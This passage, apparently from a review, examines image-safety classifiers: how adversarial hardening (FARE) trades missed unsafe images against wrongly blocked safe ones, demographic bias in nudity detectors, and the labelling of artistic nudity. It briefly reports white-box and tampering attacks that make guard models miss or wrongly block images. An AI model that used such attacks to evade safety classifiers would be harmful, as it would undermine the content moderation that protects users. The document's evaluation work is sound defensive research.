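The clean percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a small test set of 500 images per class. If so, ordinary CLIP missed three unsafe images and FARE missed eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of harmless images blocked rose from 23 to 39 of 500, an increase of 3.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about three points. In the example, the number of additional harmless images blocked could therefore range from about 200 to 6,100.

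The calculation also assumes that the service's traffic resembles the test images, but the two-class test left out suggestive pictures, which a real service would have to classify. A white-box attacker could probably cause more than 172 misses.

Accuracy on safe images fell less in the three-class test only because ordinary CLIP put more of them in the suggestive class than the hardened model did, which counted as an error. The share of safe images classified as unsafe rose by 3.2 points in both versions of the test, so that figure is the better guide for an operator who blocks only images in the unsafe class.

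Comparing FARE with the LAION detector, which people already use, exaggerates the accuracy lost to hardening. The detector classified 98.2 percent of safe images correctly, so it would block 1,782 of the 99,000, which is 5,940 fewer than FARE's 7,722. But ordinary CLIP, which isn't hardened, would block 2,772 more than the LAION detector, so nearly half the difference has nothing to do with hardening. The LAION detector has a larger encoder and learned from far more labelled images than the other two systems. A fair test would harden the LAION detector's encoder and retrain its head on the same images.

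The calculation also assumes that nobody tampers with safe images, but Shi and colleagues (2026) showed that attackers can make guard models block them. Hardening improves robustness to these attacks, though less than it does for unsafe images.

### Comparing checkers at the same false-positive rate

Lowering a checker's threshold makes it miss fewer unsafe images but block more safe ones, so one checker may have a lower miss rate than another only because it is stricter.

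Qu and colleagues found such a difference on hateful images. Q16 wrongly blocked 16.6 percent of safe images and missed 30.6 percent of hateful ones, while GPT-4V wrongly blocked 42.5 percent and missed 14.4 percent. An operator worried about misses would prefer GPT-4V, although Q16 might match it at a lower threshold. GPT-4V returned only a written verdict, so the researchers had no threshold to adjust, but its F1 over all the categories rose from 0.61 with a simple prompt to 0.71 with one that defined unsafe content and told the model to ignore its own definition.

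Researchers can avoid this problem by setting each checker's threshold so that all block the same share of safe images, then comparing how many unsafe images each one misses. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 results were easier to interpret because the false-positive rate stayed near 10 percent while the classifier caught more of the hard images.

The nudity test did not hold the false-positive rate constant. Ordinary CLIP blocked 4.6 percent of safe images and FARE blocked 7.8 percent. Both systems gave each picture the class of its nearest reference, but they could easily have applied a threshold to a score, such as the picture's highest similarity to an unsafe reference minus its highest similarity to a safe one. A threshold of zero would give the published rule, and a higher threshold would block fewer pictures.

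If the scores of safe and unsafe images followed bell curves with equal spread, lowering FARE's false-positive rate to ordinary CLIP's 4.6 percent would raise its misses from 16 to about 30 per 1,000 unsafe images, compared with 6 for ordinary CLIP. Under the same assumption for attacked images, FARE's misses would rise from 172 to about 250, still far below ordinary CLIP's 958. These estimates are rough because the real scores probably don't follow bell curves, so the researchers would have to measure the rates directly.

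Many operators would also want a false-positive rate well below 4.6 percent, which is hard to measure with a small test set. At a rate of 1 percent, 500 safe images would produce only about five mistakes. Measuring that rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 safe images. Safe images are much easier to collect than unsafe ones, so their number should rarely limit the measurement.

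### Whose pictures the checkers block

An average false-positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. Leu and colleagues ran nudity classifiers on thousands of harmless web photographs, which annotators had labelled by the subjects' apparent gender, skin tone and age. The table gives the percentage of photographs wrongly flagged.

| People shown | LAION detector | Stable Diffusion filter |
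|---|---|---|
| Women | 18.5 | 5.5 |
| Men | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Lighter skin | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Darker skin | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Under 15 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| 15 to 29 | 12.3 | 6.8 |
| 30 to 64 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 65 and over | 0.0 | 5.8 |

The LAION detector flagged pictures of women about 28 times as often as pictures of men. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of the pictures most affected the detector's score, and the maps usually highlighted faces, especially women's. One map highlighted a woman's face even though a man beside her was showing much more skin.

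Some of the gap may come from the kinds of pictures in the set. On MSCOCO, a more carefully collected set of everyday scenes, the LAION detector flagged 5.1 percent of pictures of women and 0.8 percent of pictures of men, while the Stable Diffusion filter flagged both at almost the same rate. The figures for skin tone and age are less certain because the set had about eight times as many pictures of people with lighter skin as of people with darker skin, and only 223 pictures of people aged 65 or over.

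Croce and colleagues did not break down errors by who was pictured, so their results don't show whether hardening narrows or widens such gaps. If FARE's additional false positives followed the LAION detector's pattern, most of them would be pictures of women. Researchers could check this using only harmless photographs with labels for the people in them.

### Artistic nudity and the choice of label

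Researchers disagree about what counts as an error when a classifier labels paintings of nudes. Qu and colleagues keep the label "unsafe" for an oil painting made from an explicit photograph, though they call the question open. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) count all artistic nudity as safe, but acknowledge that the line between art and pornography is disputed.

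The same augmentation can therefore raise one score and lower the other. Suppose a developer adds painted nudes labelled "unsafe" to the training set, and the share of such paintings that the checker blocks rises from 50 to 90 percent. That is a 40-point gain in recall on these pictures under the *UnsafeBench* labels, but a 40-point rise in the false-positive rate under the art study's labels. This disagreement is about what the operator wants to allow, so more data or better training can't settle it. Papers could report results on painted nudity separately so operators can apply their own policy.

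Riccio and colleagues tested three public classifiers on 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had removed, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. The table gives the percentage of each set that the classifiers flagged as unsafe.

| Classifier | Censored art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7 | 8.0 | 95.8 |
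| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9 | 35.8 | 94.7 |
| Private Detector | 21.5 | 7.4 | 72.2 |

Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, blocked the least art but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is simply more permissive, so its low false-positive rate doesn't mean that it is better at telling art from pornography. The false-positive rates for censored art are also higher than they would be for contemporary art in general, because a platform had already removed every work in that set.

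Two of the three classifiers also flagged female nudes on WikiArt more often than male ones. NudeNet flagged 8.3 percent of female nudes and 5.5 percent of male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7 and 4.5 percent. OpenNSFW2 showed almost no overall difference. Style seemed to matter too. All three classifiers flagged 11 of 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani.

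Retraining the classifiers on art helped only with similar art. Riccio and colleagues fine-tuned them on WikiArt nudes labelled safe and pornography labelled unsafe. All three then correctly classified more than 95 percent of held-out images from those two sources, but each labelled only about 60 percent of the censored works safe. Private Detector's share fell from 78.5 to 57.9 percent. The classifiers may have learned to treat a painted style as a sign of safety, which would help explain these results because about two-thirds of the censored works are photographs or photorealistic drawings. Relying on style in this way would probably also lower their scores on *UnsafeBench*, which counts restyled nudity as unsafe.

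Riccio and colleagues got better results on art by using an ordinary CLIP model to compare each picture with five phrases for pornography and five for artistic nudity. This method cleared 84.7 percent of the censored works and 97.9 percent of the WikiArt nudes, but it caught only 82.8 percent of the pornography, compared with NudeNet's 95.8 percent. None of the pornographic pictures it missed showed sexual intercourse, and most showed women in refined poses and lighting.
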